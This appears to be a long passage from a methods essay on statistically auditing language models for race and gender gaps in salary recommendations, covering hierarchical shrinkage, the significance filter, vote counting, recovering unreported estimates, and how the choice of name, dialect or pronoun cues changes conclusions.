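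An auditor should first convert each salary to a percentage of the average for its occupation. Otherwise, a few highly paid occupations would dominate the result. GPT-3.5 offered White men about $367,000 as surgeons and $54,000 as painters, so a 1% gap is nearly seven times as many dollars for surgeons.

Researchers can also run one test per occupation instead of seven. In the version without biographies, Nghiem and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of all eight race-gender groups could be equal. For GPT-3.5, the test was significant in nine of 28 occupations, and White men got above-average offers in all nine. This result is much stronger evidence than the four gender gaps, which came from averages over all races.

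A pooled test can miss gaps that run in opposite directions, because they cancel. Kline and colleagues found that employers on average contacted men and women equally often, so a pooled test would have found no gap. But the gap between men and women varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, more than the 1.9 points for race, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Abeliuk and colleagues found a similar reversal between models, with Qwen-2.5 more positive towards users with low-status names and GPT-4o mini showing the opposite pattern.

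The auditor should also test whether the gaps vary more between occupations than their standard errors would explain. For each occupation, the auditor subtracts the average gap from the occupation's gap, divides the result by the standard error, and squares it. With 28 occupations and independent errors, these squares add up to about 27 if the true gap is the same everywhere. Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.67% across occupations and each has a standard error of 1.34%. The sum is then 42, and a sum at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The true gap probably differs between occupations, although this test can't show which ones stand out.

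### Counting directions

A quick check is to count how many of the gaps favour men, including gaps that aren't significant. If there were no true gaps, about 14 of 28 should favour men, and if the occupations were also independent, 20 or more would go in the same direction about 4% of the time. Ignoring the size of the gaps prevents one extreme occupation from determining the result, but it also gives the check less power than a pooled test.

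The direction of the gaps can also help in interpreting a list of significant results, because a false positive is equally likely to go in either direction. GPT-3.5's four gender gaps split three to one, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 63% of the time. Llama 3's twelve gaps split eleven to one, and with a coin, a split at least that uneven would come up only 0.6% of the time. When Sorokovikova and colleagues had models grade a user's exam answers, in every significant case the model accepted a woman's answers more often than a man's, even when the answers were wrong.

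In the table with biographies, White women got less than White men in 35 of the 38 cells that have a figure, and Black men got more than White men in 32 of 35. Chance could not plausibly explain either count if the cells were independent, but they all use the same 40 White men's names, and each group's own 40 names recur in every occupation. One unlucky list of names could therefore produce gaps in the same direction across many occupations. Shuffling the names and repeating the count would show how often that happens. A proper count of the gaps in each direction would also need the figures for the blank cells.

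### Shrinking noisy occupations towards the average

A hierarchical model estimates all the occupations together. It treats their true gaps as varying around a common average, and it pulls each estimate towards that average, which statisticians call shrinkage or partial pooling. In the simplest case the formula is:

shrunken gap = average gap + w × (observed gap − average gap)

w = true variance / (true variance + squared standard error)

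The true variance measures how much the true gaps differ between occupations. The auditor can estimate it by subtracting the squared standard error from the variance of the observed gaps. In the example above, that is 1.67² − 1.34², or about 1.0, so the true gaps have a standard deviation of about 1%. The weight w is then 1/(1 + 1.8), or 0.36.

Suppose the average gap is 1.5% in favour of men and the observed gap for surgeons is 5%. The shrunken estimate for surgeons is 1.5 + 0.36 × 3.5, or about 2.8%, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.2% to 4.3%. An occupation that seems to favour women by 1% shrinks to a gap of 0.6% in favour of men. If the standard error for surgeons were 2.5% instead of 1.34%, the weight would fall from 0.36 to 0.14 and the estimate to 2.0%. A noisy occupation is therefore much less likely to produce the headline result.

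Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with a study of coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance test, at eight schools. The estimated benefits ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18. After shrinkage, they ranged only from 5 to 11. The highest estimate fell from 28 to 11 because there was almost no evidence that the benefit really differed between schools.

They then simulated 1,000 such studies with small true differences between the schools and compared every pair of schools, again making 28 comparisons per study. Ordinary tests produced at least one significant difference in 47% of the studies, and only 63% of all significant differences were in the right direction. The hierarchical model produced at least one in 5% of the studies, and 89% of its significant differences were in the right direction.

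Shrinkage can produce more findings than a correction for multiple comparisons. When Gelman and colleagues compared average maths scores between US states, where the true differences are large, the hierarchical model found more clear differences than a correction based on the false discovery rate. The amount of shrinkage depends on how much of the variation is noise, whereas Bonferroni sets the same threshold regardless of the data.

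The closest precedent for a table of occupations is *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), in which Kline, Rose and Walters graded 97 of the employers from their earlier experiment. The average gap in contact rates was about 10% in favour of White names, but the standard error for a single employer was just as large. Twenty-one employers appeared to favour Black names. A joint test gave a p-value of 0.94 for the hypothesis that none of them really did, so noise could easily explain all 21. If a few occupations in a salary audit appear to favour women, the explanation may be the same.

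Shrinkage also changed the order of the employers. The employer with the largest raw gap fell to second, behind one whose raw gap had been sixth. Even after shrinkage, a full ranking would have put nearly a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order. Kline and colleagues therefore sorted the employers into four grades, which reduced the share of misordered pairs to about 5%. On average, employers with the worst grade favoured White applicants by about 22%, and those with the best grade by about 3%. Many audits rank the occupations with the widest gaps, but that ranking is probably no more reliable than a full ranking of employers, so sorting occupations into two or three grades would be safer.

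Grading matters more when someone will act on the result. Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) withheld the employers' names in the first version of their report card and disclosed them in the final one.

The simple shrinkage formula pulls each occupation's estimated gap towards the average gap. If the women's list contains names that get unusually low salaries, that average is wrong, and shrinkage doesn't correct it. For a salary audit, the statistical model needs a term for names that is shared across all occupations, as well as the terms for occupations.

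### The case against correction

Gelman and colleagues object to correcting for multiple comparisons in most social research. A correction protects against reporting a gap when the true gap is exactly zero, and they doubt that real effects are ever exactly zero. They worry more about getting the direction of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size. Bonferroni widens the interval around a noisy estimate of 5% but leaves the estimate at 5%, while a hierarchical model moves it to a more plausible value.

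The argument about size is convincing for salary audits, because readers tend to remember the estimate and forget the interval. The argument about zero is weaker, because a language model at temperature zero may well give the same round salary to every name on the list, whereas two schools never have exactly the same effect. The model's true gap for that occupation is then zero or too small to matter.

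Gelman and colleagues also accept that Bonferroni can be reasonable when true effects are tiny and the researcher could have chosen among many comparisons. Their example is a study reporting that very attractive parents have more daughters than other parents (52% against 44%, p = 0.015). They count 20 comparisons the researcher could have made with the same data, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0025, so the result is no longer significant. Auditors who pick the most striking occupation after seeing the results have much the same problem.

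The weakness of a hierarchical model is that it assumes the true gaps come from one common distribution. With biographies, GPT-3.5's gaps were mostly within 2% of zero, but for rappers and models it offered Black, Hispanic and Asian women between 4.2% and 8.0% more than White men. If these exceptions are real, shrinking them towards an average near zero would hide some of the largest gaps in the audit. Gelman and colleagues recommend building knowledge of such differences into the model and warn against treating every combination of group and outcome as interchangeable. A salary audit would therefore use separate terms for occupation, group and language model instead of one pool of 392 gaps. The auditor could also add a predictor, such as whether the job is in entertainment, so that the gaps for rappers shrink towards those for other performers rather than those for accountants.

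## Reading tables that leave out non-significant results

A hierarchical model needs an estimate for every occupation, but published audits often leave some out. Nghiem and colleagues left 166 of the 392 cells in their table blank, 89 for GPT-3.5 and 77 for Llama 3, and explain that a blank means the difference was not statistically significant. Some of their charts omit whole occupations. In the version without biographies, the chart of gender gaps covers only four occupations for GPT-3.5 and 12 for Llama 3.

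Reporting only statistically significant results is known as the significance filter. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020), van Zwet and Cator plot more than a million results from medical papers published between 1976 and 2019. Results within two standard errors of zero are strikingly rare, which they attribute to selective reporting. Among 732 results they gathered from a stage before researchers had picked the significant ones, small results were the most common.

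### What a blank cell can mean

A blank cell may mean that the model treats the two groups alike, or that the gap is too small for the audit to detect. In the invented audit with a standard error of 1.34%, a cell is left blank whenever the estimate is between -2.63% and 2.63%. That happens 95% of the time if there is no gap and 88% of the time if the true gap is 1%, so a blank cell barely helps a reader distinguish the two cases.

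A blank in the published table could stand for a much larger gap in some rows than in others. In the analysis with biographies, all seven gaps in a row should have the same standard error, because every group has the same number of salaries and the statistical model assumes the same spread for all of them. Every omitted gap must therefore be smaller than the smallest gap printed in its row. For GPT-3.5, the smallest printed gap is 0.2% for paralegals but 5.4% for rappers. White women could have received 5% less or 5% more than White men as rappers, and the cell would still be blank.

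### Leaving blanks out or counting them as zero

The average gap across occupations depends on how the reader treats the blank cells. GPT-3.5 offered White women significantly less than White men in 19 occupations, and the other nine cells are blank. The table shows the average gap when those nine are treated in four different ways, with the smallest printed gap in each row as the limit for the blank cells.

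| Treatment of the nine blanks | Average gap for White women |
|---|---|
| Left out | −0.80% |
| Counted as zero | −0.54% |
| Set to the limit, against women | −1.08% |
| Set to the limit, in favour of women | −0.01% |

Ignoring the blank cells discards small estimates and keeps large ones. Counting the blank cells as zero treats a gap that the audit couldn't measure well as if the audit had shown there was none.

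Researchers who combine published studies have the same problem. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, a review of risk factors for extremism, reports an analysis run twice, once without an unreported result and once with that result set to zero. The reviewers expected the first version to overstate the effect and the second to understate it. In a salary audit, the true average may fall outside the two estimates, because a gap left blank in the table could favor either men or women. If most of the nine blanks are gaps against women, the true average could be worse than −0.80%.

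Two occupations, rapper and model, account for nearly two-thirds of the uncertainty in this example. Without them, the average for White women must lie between about −0.8% and −0.4%, which is fairly informative for a table with so many missing figures.

### One audit with and without the filter

Nghiem and colleagues also report averages that the filter did not affect. They compared the models' gender gaps with official US earnings for 16 occupations and included all 16, significant or not. The table below gives the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction.

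| Model and version | Significant occupations only | The 16 matched occupations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no biographies | 1.13% | 0.14% |
| Llama 3, no biographies | 3.75% | 0.42% |
| GPT-3.5, with biographies | 0.73% | 0.40% |
| Llama 3, with biographies | 1.17% | 1.01% |

Without biographies, the averages over significant occupations are eight or nine times as large. The filter accounts for only part of that difference, because the two columns also cover different occupations. Of GPT-3.5's four significant occupations (attorney, DJ, physician and composer), only attorney is among the 16 in the matched set. That set also lacks surgeons, comedians and poets, for whom Llama 3 showed some of its widest gaps between race-gender groups.

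For Llama 3, the twelve gaps average 3.75%, so they add up to 45 percentage points. Even if the gaps in the other 16 occupations were all zero, the average over all 28 would be 45/28, or 1.6%. So the filter can explain at most the drop from 3.75% to 1.6%. The rest of the drop, to 0.42%, comes from looking at different occupations.

The two columns show opposite effects of adding biographies. Among occupations with significant gaps, the average gap was smaller with biographies on both models. Across the 16 matched occupations, the average gap more than doubled on both. The matched figures are the better guide because they compare the same occupations. Without biographies, each name had only one prompt text per occupation, which the researchers sent twice, and mostly larger gaps reached significance. With 20 biographies per name, many small gaps also reached significance, which lowered the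 average of the significant gaps.

The matched figures also show that some of the blanks were gaps close to zero. Fifteen of the 16 occupations are missing from GPT-3.5's chart without biographies, and their gaps can average at most about 0.15%.

### Errors of size and direction

A significant result from a noisy audit usually exaggerates the gap. If the true gap is 1% and the standard error is 1.34%, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 2.6 times the true gap.

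Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, show how to calculate how much significant results exaggerate the true gap on average, and the risk that they get its direction wrong. The upper threshold of 2.63% is 1.21 standard errors above the true gap, and 11.2% of estimates land above it. The lower threshold of −2.63% is 2.71 standard errors below the true gap, and 0.3% of estimates land below it. The power is the sum, about 12%. About 3% of the significant results show the wrong group ahead.

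The average exaggeration is easiest to find by simulation. A program draws many estimates from a normal distribution with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 1.34%, discards those between −2.63% and 2.63%, and averages the sizes of the rest. The answer is 3.3%, or 3.3 times the true gap. The same calculation for other true gaps gives this table:

| True gap | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration | Wrong direction |
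|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 3.1% | – | – |
| 0.5% | 7% | 3.2% | 6.4 times | 15% |
| 1% | 12% | 3.3% | 3.3 times | 3% |
| 2% | 32% | 3.5% | 1.7 times | 0.1% |
| 3% | 61% | 3.8% | 1.3 times | under 0.01% |
| 4% | 85% | 4.4% | 1.1 times | under 0.01% |

The average significant estimate is 3.1% when there is no true gap and only 3.8% when the true gap is 3%. In a noisy audit, the average of the printed gaps therefore mostly reflects the standard error.

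A table that prints only significant gaps can still mislead if it gives a confidence interval for each one. Van Zwet and Cator prove that when power is 50% or less, the 95% intervals of significant results contain the true value less than 95% of the time. With a true gap of 1% and a standard error of 1.34%, the printed intervals would contain the true gap only about 75% of the time. Van Zwet and Cator also point out that correcting for multiple comparisons lowers power, so significant results exaggerate the true value even more. Under the Bonferroni correction for 28 occupations, a gap would need to reach 4.2% to be printed, more than four times the true 1%.

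All of these figures depend on the assumed true gap. Gelman and Carlin say it should come from outside the study, because an estimate that has reached significance is probably too large. In one of their examples, a study reported that women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of about 8 points. Gelman and Carlin consider 2 points a generous guess for the true difference, since few voters change their minds during a campaign. If the true difference were 2 points, a significant result would be nearly ten times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

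A true gap of 1% is a reasonable assumption for a salary audit, since the unfiltered averages above range from 0.14% to 1.01%. The standard error of 1.34% was probably too high for most of the audit by Nghiem and colleagues, who set the temperature to zero. A result in van Zwet and Cator implies that noise alone produces gaps with an average size of about 0.8 standard errors. GPT-3.5's average gap over the matched occupations was 0.14%, so its standard errors there were typically below about 0.2%. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.5% for Llama 3. The exaggeration in the matched occupations was probably much milder than 3.3 times, though nobody can calculate it for surgeons or rappers without the standard errors for those occupations.

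*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues against using these two measures to design or interpret studies, in favor of tests against a minimum effect. The objection to measuring errors of direction has some force for language models, because a model may give both groups exactly the same salary, in which case neither direction is right. But an average of only the significant gaps is still a statistically biased estimate.

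### Comparing a filled cell with a blank one

In the table with biographies, Llama 3 offers White women 0.5% less than White men as paralegals, and the cell for teachers is blank. The smallest printed gap in the row for teachers is 0.8%, so the missing figure could be −0.7%, a larger gap than the one for paralegals. The table therefore doesn't show that the model underpays White women as paralegals but not as teachers.

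The right test is of the difference between the two gaps. Suppose the gap is −0.5% for paralegals with a standard error of 0.25%, and −0.7% for teachers with a standard error of 0.4%. Only the first is significant. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, and if the errors are independent its standard error is

√(0.25² + 0.4²) = 0.47 percentage points.

The difference is less than half its standard error, with a p-value of about 0.67, so these figures give no reason to think the model treats the two occupations differently. But the published table is also compatible with a missing figure of +0.7%, which would make the difference 1.2 points and the p-value about 0.01.

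With the full data, the auditor doesn't need to assume independent errors, because the same 80 names appear in both occupations. The auditor can convert each name's salary in each occupation to a percentage of that occupation's average, then subtract the teacher percentage from the paralegal percentage. This gives one difference per name, and the auditor can compare the 40 differences for women's names with the 40 for men's.

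Comparing two groups in the same row also requires a direct test. For surgeon positions, GPT-3.5 offered Asian women 0.4% less than White men, and the cell for Black women is blank. To find out whether the model treats Asian and Black women differently, the auditor should compare their salaries with each other.

Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern made this argument in their 2006 article "The Difference Between 'Significant' and 'Not Significant' Is Not Itself Statistically Significant." *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, an article on teaching statistics, retells their example of two drugs that help sick mice stay on a rotating rod. One drug adds 25 seconds and the other adds 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first result has a p-value of 0.012 and the second 0.32, but the 15-second difference between the drugs has a standard error of about 14, so it is not statistically significant.

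The p-values can be even further apart. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) describes two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would dismiss the first and call the second very strong evidence, but the two estimates differ by only 1.5 times the standard error of either one, which will often happen by chance.

The mistake is common even among scientists who study group differences. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examines papers that asked whether males and females respond differently to a treatment. In those papers, researchers tested the difference between the two responses only 29% of the time. Otherwise, they most often noted that one sex had a significant result and the other did not.

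### Counting occupations with "less" and "more"

Nghiem and colleagues summarise their large table by counting the occupations in which each group got significantly less or more than White men:

| Group | GPT-3.5 less | GPT-3.5 more | Llama 3 less | Llama 3 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 19 | 0 | 16 | 3 |
| Black men | 1 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Black women | 6 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Hispanic men | 5 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
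| Hispanic women | 11 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| Asian men | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Asian women | 13 | 5 | 11 | 3 |

Methodologists call counting significant results "vote counting". *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2019), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of medical research, calls vote counting based on statistical significance "unacceptable". The count ignores the size of each gap and depends on the precision of the estimates as well as on the bias.

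GPT-3.5 looks worse for White women than Llama 3 when we count the occupations marked "less", with 19 against 16. But those gaps average 0.8% for GPT-3.5 and 1.8% for Llama 3. If GPT-3.5's salaries vary less, smaller gaps will be statistically significant, so it can have more occupations marked "less" even if it is less biased.

Comparisons between groups in this table are also unreliable. GPT-3.5 offered Black men more than White men in 16 occupations, but offered Hispanic men more than White men in only seven, all among those 16. In eight of the other nine, the cell for Hispanic men is blank, so GPT-3.5 may have offered them nearly as much as Black men, but not quite enough for the difference from White men to be significant. Nghiem and colleagues report that Black names received higher offers than White men's names in more occupations than other non-White names did. That count is correct,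 but it doesn't show how much more Black names were offered than Hispanic names.

When power is low, counting significant results can hide a consistent bias. If an audit covered 28 occupations, each with a true gap of 1% and a standard error of 1.34%, on average about three gaps would be significant and the other 25 would be left blank. A reader may well conclude that the model is fair in nearly all the occupations. Yet the average gap over all 28 would typically be between two and four standard errors from zero, depending on how strongly each name's deviations are correlated across occupations.

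Vote-counting can also wrongly favor an effect. *Why vote-counting is bad* gives an example in which two small studies find large effects and a much larger one finds almost none. The vote is two to one for an effect, although the largest study contradicts it.

### Recovering the missing figures

The limits from each row are the easiest to recover, and they show that 133 of the 166 blank estimates must be smaller than about 1% in either direction. The main exceptions are GPT-3.5's rows for rappers and models, and Llama 3's row for DJs, which is entirely blank and so has no limit. Because the same threshold applied to the whole row, these limits hold for the estimates even if the published standard errors are too small. The true gaps could still lie outside the limits.

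*Is radicalization a family issue?*, the plan for another review of research on extremism, uses a similar rule. When a study reports only its significant results, the reviewers assume that a missing effect lies between zero and the smallest significant one. They can limit the range to one side of zero because they usually know the direction of the missing effect. Nghiem and colleagues don't report the direction of their missing effects, so those could lie on either side of zero.

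A statistical model for censored data, meaning values known only to lie within a range, can estimate the average gap from the filled and blank cells together. It uses the value of each printed gap and, for each blank, the probability that an estimate falls between the two significance thresholds. The software then finds the average gap that makes the whole table most probable.

Suppose an audit of 28 occupations, each with a standard error of 1.34%, reports gaps of 2.8%, 3.1% and 3.9% and leaves the other 25 cells blank because they were not significant. Averaging the three reported gaps gives 3.3%, and counting the blanks as zero gives 0.35%. If the true gap is the same everywhere and the errors are independent, the censored model gives 1.0%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2% to 1.8%. The 25 blanks are strong evidence against a true gap of 3.3%, which would have produced far more than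 three significant results.

The *metansue* software does a more general version of this for collections of studies. It works out the range each unreported effect must lie in, estimates the expected effect within that range, and fills in many random values to reflect the uncertainty. It also allows the true effect to differ between studies. *Verbal learning and hippocampal dysfunction in schizophrenia* used the method because leaving out studies that didn't report their non-significant correlations would have biased the result towards the larger correlations that were reported.

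For a salary audit, the software would need a correct standard error for every cell and a term for the names that the occupations share. If the standard errors were too small, the software would treat noise as real differences between occupations.

Getting the original data is better than any reconstruction. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* obtained missing figures for 21 studies from online supplements, for six by reprocessing the original data, and for eight by asking the researchers. The schizophrenia reviewers were less successful, receiving three useful replies to ten requests.

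With a language model, an auditor can sometimes regenerate the data. Nghiem and colleagues list all 320 names and print their prompts, and Meta has released the weights of Llama 3. Anyone with suitable hardware could rerun the version without biographies, which takes 8,960 prompts if each name is paired with each occupation once. The answers might differ slightly from the originals, but the new table would include every result, significant or not.

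### Printing every estimate

An auditor should print all the estimates with their intervals and mark the significant ones. For the table with biographies, if all seven gaps in a row have the same standard error, one extra column per language model is enough, because a reader can compute any interval as the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The full table would then contain 392 gaps and 56 standard errors.

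The best argument for leaving cells blank is readability. Few readers want to study 392 numbers, and some will see patterns in the noise. Van Zwet and Cator quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote in 1926 that he preferred to set the significance level at 5% and "ignore entirely all results which fail to reach this level." They agree that focusing on significant results makes sense when time is limited, since it keeps researchers from chasing noise.

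An auditor can draw attention to the significant gaps without leaving out the others. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Go Figure* for brain images, which have traditionally shown only the regions that pass a threshold. Their images show significant regions in full colour with an outline, and other regions more faintly as the evidence weakens. A salary table could print significant gaps in bold and the rest in grey.

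Taylor and colleagues use four hypothetical sets of brain data to show how hiding weak results removes important information. One set has similar activity in both halves of the brain, one has opposite activity in the two halves, one has activity almost entirely on the right, and one looks like noise. All four produce the same picture when the weaker results are hidden.

GPT-3.5's row for interior designers has the same ambiguity. It has one figure, 0.5% more for Black men than for White men, and six blanks that fit either of two explanations. If the other six groups also got about 0.4% more than White men, the model probably makes low offers to the White men's names. If those six gaps are scattered around zero, the explanation has to do with the Black men's names.

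Readers who find a full table too dense may prefer a chart with a dot and an interval for each occupation. The auditor can discuss only the clearest results in the text and put the rest in an appendix. Publishing a file with the average salary for each name, occupation and model also helps. For this audit, the file would have 17,920 rows, few enough for a spreadsheet. Other researchers could use it to run the direct comparisons that the published table doesn't allow.

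Claims that a gap is absent need the same evidence as claims that one exists. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* recommends giving effect sizes and confidence intervals when claiming that a brain region was not active. A salary auditor who writes that a model shows no gap for teachers should likewise report the estimate and its interval, so readers can tell an estimate of 0.1% ± 0.2% from one of 0.1% ± 5%.

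## Checking that the gap follows the group and not the wording

Suppose an audit finds that a model offers women 2% less than men, with a 95% interval from 1.8% to 2.2%. The gap is clearly more than noise, but its cause may not be gender. The women's names could be rarer than the men's, or the gap could depend on one sentence in the prompt or one version of the model. Repeating the same queries would narrow the interval but wouldn't rule out any of these explanations.

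### What else a name signals

Auditors usually choose names that people strongly associate with a group, which tends to favour unusual ones. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) takes names from three published lists and keeps the 50 most distinctive for each combination of race and gender. One list of White men includes Avrohom, Menno and Patryk, which probably signal religion or national origin as well as race. One list of Black men has Jadarius and Tayvion, while another has Roosevelt and Ulysses, which suggest someone much older.

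According to *AgentFairBench* (2026), an audit of AI agents' decisions, studies of how people perceive names show that the racial signal varies from name to name and is confounded with socioeconomic status. Class alone can affect a model's answer. In one hiring test in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026), models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. A name's class associations could therefore widen a racial gap or hide one.

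A model might also split a rare name like Tayvion into several tokens while keeping Scott as one. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) examined the number of tokens as a separate influence on name bias in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are long out of date.

Surnames can cause the same problem. Salinas and colleagues gave their Black first names the surname Washington and their White first names the surname Becker. The racial gaps they measured therefore combine the effect of many first names with the effect of a single pair of surnames, and we cannot separate the two using their data. The gender gaps don't have this problem, because men and women share both surnames.

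### Names, statements, dialect and past conversations

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and two smaller models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B. In the prompts, users asked for advice about health, pay or the law. In the salary prompts, users gave the job, location, education and experience, and asked what starting salary to request.

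They signalled race in four ways and separately asked each model to infer the user's race from the prompt. The last column shows how often GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black when the cue was meant to signal that.

| Cue | What the prompt contained | Inferred as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | A note that the user is, for example, a Black male | 99.3% |
| First name | A note that the user's name is, for example, Tyrone | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list |
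| Dialect | The question in African American Vernacular English | 9.7% |
| Past conversation | An earlier chat between a Black user and a chatbot | 0.2% |

For gender they used the same cues except dialect.

Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on three topics, which gives nine combinations. For each combination, they compared the average outcomes of Black and White users separately under each cue, counting every name list and every source of conversations as its own cue. Each comparison found that the model favoured Black users, favoured White users, or treated them equally. A case is one cue in one combination, and it conflicts if its result differs from the result for most cues in that combination. For race, 23 of 71 cases (32.4%) conflicted, and for gender, 14 of 62 (22.6%) did. In salary advice alone, 8 of 24 cases conflicted for race and 6 of 21 for gender.

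The paper concludes that an audit with one cue would get the direction of the gap wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. That is too strong, because the conflicts it counts include those between a verdict of equal treatment and a verdict that one group does better. The majority verdict may also be wrong. Three of the seven gender cues are name lists, which is nearly a majority, and this may be why names never conflicted with the majority for gender.

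Some of the conflicts also involve very small gaps. With up to a million prompts per cue, even a difference of a fraction of a percent can be statistically significant. The salaries GPT-5.2 advised for Black users ranged from 0.1% lower to 1.8% higher, depending on the cue. For OLMo2 the range was 8% lower to 0.6% higher, so an auditor could report a large gap or almost none depending on which cue they chose.

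The type of cue changed salaries more than race did. GPT-5.2's average recommendation ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 across the cue types and a version with no cue, while repeated runs of the same prompts had a standard deviation of at most $676. An auditor should therefore give both groups the same type of cue. Comparing prompts that contain women's names with prompts that contain no name would mix the effect of gender with the effect of adding a name.

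The dialect test breaks this rule, because its White comparison group is the plain question in standard English. OLMo2 recommended a salary 8% lower when the question was in dialect, but it never inferred from the dialect that the user was Black, so it probably responded to the style of the sentence.

The three name lists changed the models' answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99 across prompts. But Black and White names also had a correlation of about 0.99 with each other, so the figure mostly reflects the effect of adding any name at all. It is therefore weak evidence that the choice of names hardly matters.

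A sensible minimum for a salary audit is two types of cue, such as names and an explicit statement, with the gap reported separately for each. If there is no gap with names, the auditor should check whether the model connects those names with the group. With two of the three name lists, GPT-5.2 inferred a Black user from fewer than one in eight of the Black-cued prompts, so finding no gap could just mean that the signal was weak. If the gap is missing only with the explicit statement, the model's training may have suppressed it in prompts that mention race or gender openly.

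### How one number can remove a gap

Salinas and colleagues built their 42 prompts from 14 situations, such as buying a used car, predicting an election or making a job offer. Each situation came in three versions. The first gave almost no details, the second added a description, and the third also added a relevant number, such as the car's estimated value.

The abstract describes the biases as consistent across all 42 prompts, but the results are less uniform. GPT-4's answers disadvantaged Black people and women in most situations but favoured Black athletes in the basketball prompts. When the user wanted to buy a house, adding a description created a racial gap and reversed the gender gap.

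The added number, called an anchor, made the suggested purchase prices nearly identical for all groups, and it removed the gaps in most other situations too. In the hiring prompts, the anchor was the candidate's previous salary. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the same model is biased, just because one of them included a previous salary.

An employer whose software gives the model a salary range or a previous salary should include it in the audit. However, an audit that gives both candidates the same previous salary can't detect a pay gap carried over from their last jobs. If a woman's last job paid 5% less than an equally qualified man's, a model that stays close to the previous salary will pass on that gap.

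### Gender compared with everything else in the prompt

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger and colleagues' audit of ChatGPT, shows how small a gender gap can be compared with other influences on the answer. They combined four options for pronouns, 50 for university, 19 for major and two for point of view (the employee's or the employer's) to make 7,600 prompts. They sent each prompt 13 times to each of four versions of ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, for a total of 98,800 prompts per version.

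| Comparison | Difference in average salary |
|---|---|
| "He" and "she", employee's prompt | about $1,000 |
| Employee's and employer's prompt, same version | $4,321 to $22,907 |
| Two versions, employee's prompt | $3,602 to $34,028 |
| Two versions, employer's prompt | $800 to $21,438 |

The largest figure comes from a table in the 2024 preprint, but the preprint's text gives $20,197 for the same pair of versions. Both figures are at least 20 times the gender gap.

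Universities and majors also mattered more than pronouns, although many of those differences changed from one version to the next. In slides on the study, Geiger and colleagues report that some versions recommended salaries about 5% to 10% lower for graduates of fictional universities and diploma mills. The gender gap was about 1%.

A difference between the two points of view is not bias, since an employee should open with a higher figure than an employer. It matters for a bias audit only if the gender gap changes as well, which it did:

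| Version | Employee's prompt | Employer's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $1,324 more for "he" | $132 more for "he" |
| GPT-4o | $809 more for "he" | $551 more for "she" |

Each average is based on thousands of answers, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the change. Neither gap under the employer's prompt passed the very strict significance threshold that Geiger and colleagues used. An auditor who tested only the employee's prompt would conclude that GPT-4o recommends higher salaries for men, and would miss that the employer's prompt gives no evidence of this.

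The form of the cue may explain this. The employee's prompt has a sentence that begins "My pronouns are", while the employer's prompt refers to the candidate as "she" or "he". Geiger and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT replaces gendered pronouns before they reach the model but leaves the "My pronouns are" sentences unchanged. They have no direct evidence for this, and another possible explanation is that a whole sentence about pronouns influences the model more than a single word.

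Adding a sentence that stated pronouns had an effect of its own. On one version of GPT-3.5, a they/them sentence raised the average salary recommendation by $3,936 over the same prompt without it, the largest pronoun gap in the study. Comparing "she/her" with "he/him" avoids this problem because both prompts contain a pronoun sentence.

### Spreading the queries over many prompts

Using many prompts costs no more than using one. Gan and colleagues, whose simulated audits did much better with many templates than with one, also varied how widely an audit spread its 200 responses over 18 conditions, which differed in things like the task and the role the model had to play:

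| Conditions covered | Average error | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| 4 | 6.28 points | 12.1% |
| 9 | 3.80 points | 8.1% |
| 18 | 1.85 points | 5.7% |

Two audits of the same model differed by 14.36 points on average when each used one random template, and by 2.63 points when each drew its responses from all the templates.

Wording alone matters less than these figures suggest. Gan and colleagues also asked for agreement with the same statement in several equivalent ways. The answer changed in 10.5% of cases across three wordings, but it also changed in 6.3% of cases when they sent one wording three times, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording was random variation between runs. Wording would probably have an even smaller effect on a salary gap.

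An auditor who wants a conclusion that holds across wordings can treat each wording as one observation. Suppose five wordings give gaps of 2.4%, 1.9%, 2.8%, 0.3% and 2.1%. The average is 1.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.96% and a standard error of 0.96/√5 = 0.43%. With five observations, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the average, from 0.7% to 3.1%. The gap probably holds for similar wordings, but it is worth checking why the fourth wording gave only 0.3%.

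Every wording must use the same candidates for both groups. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five models to rate job applicants from 1 to 5. One rewording of the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but they found that their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications in that part of the study. When they compared the wordings on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

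### Placebo comparisons

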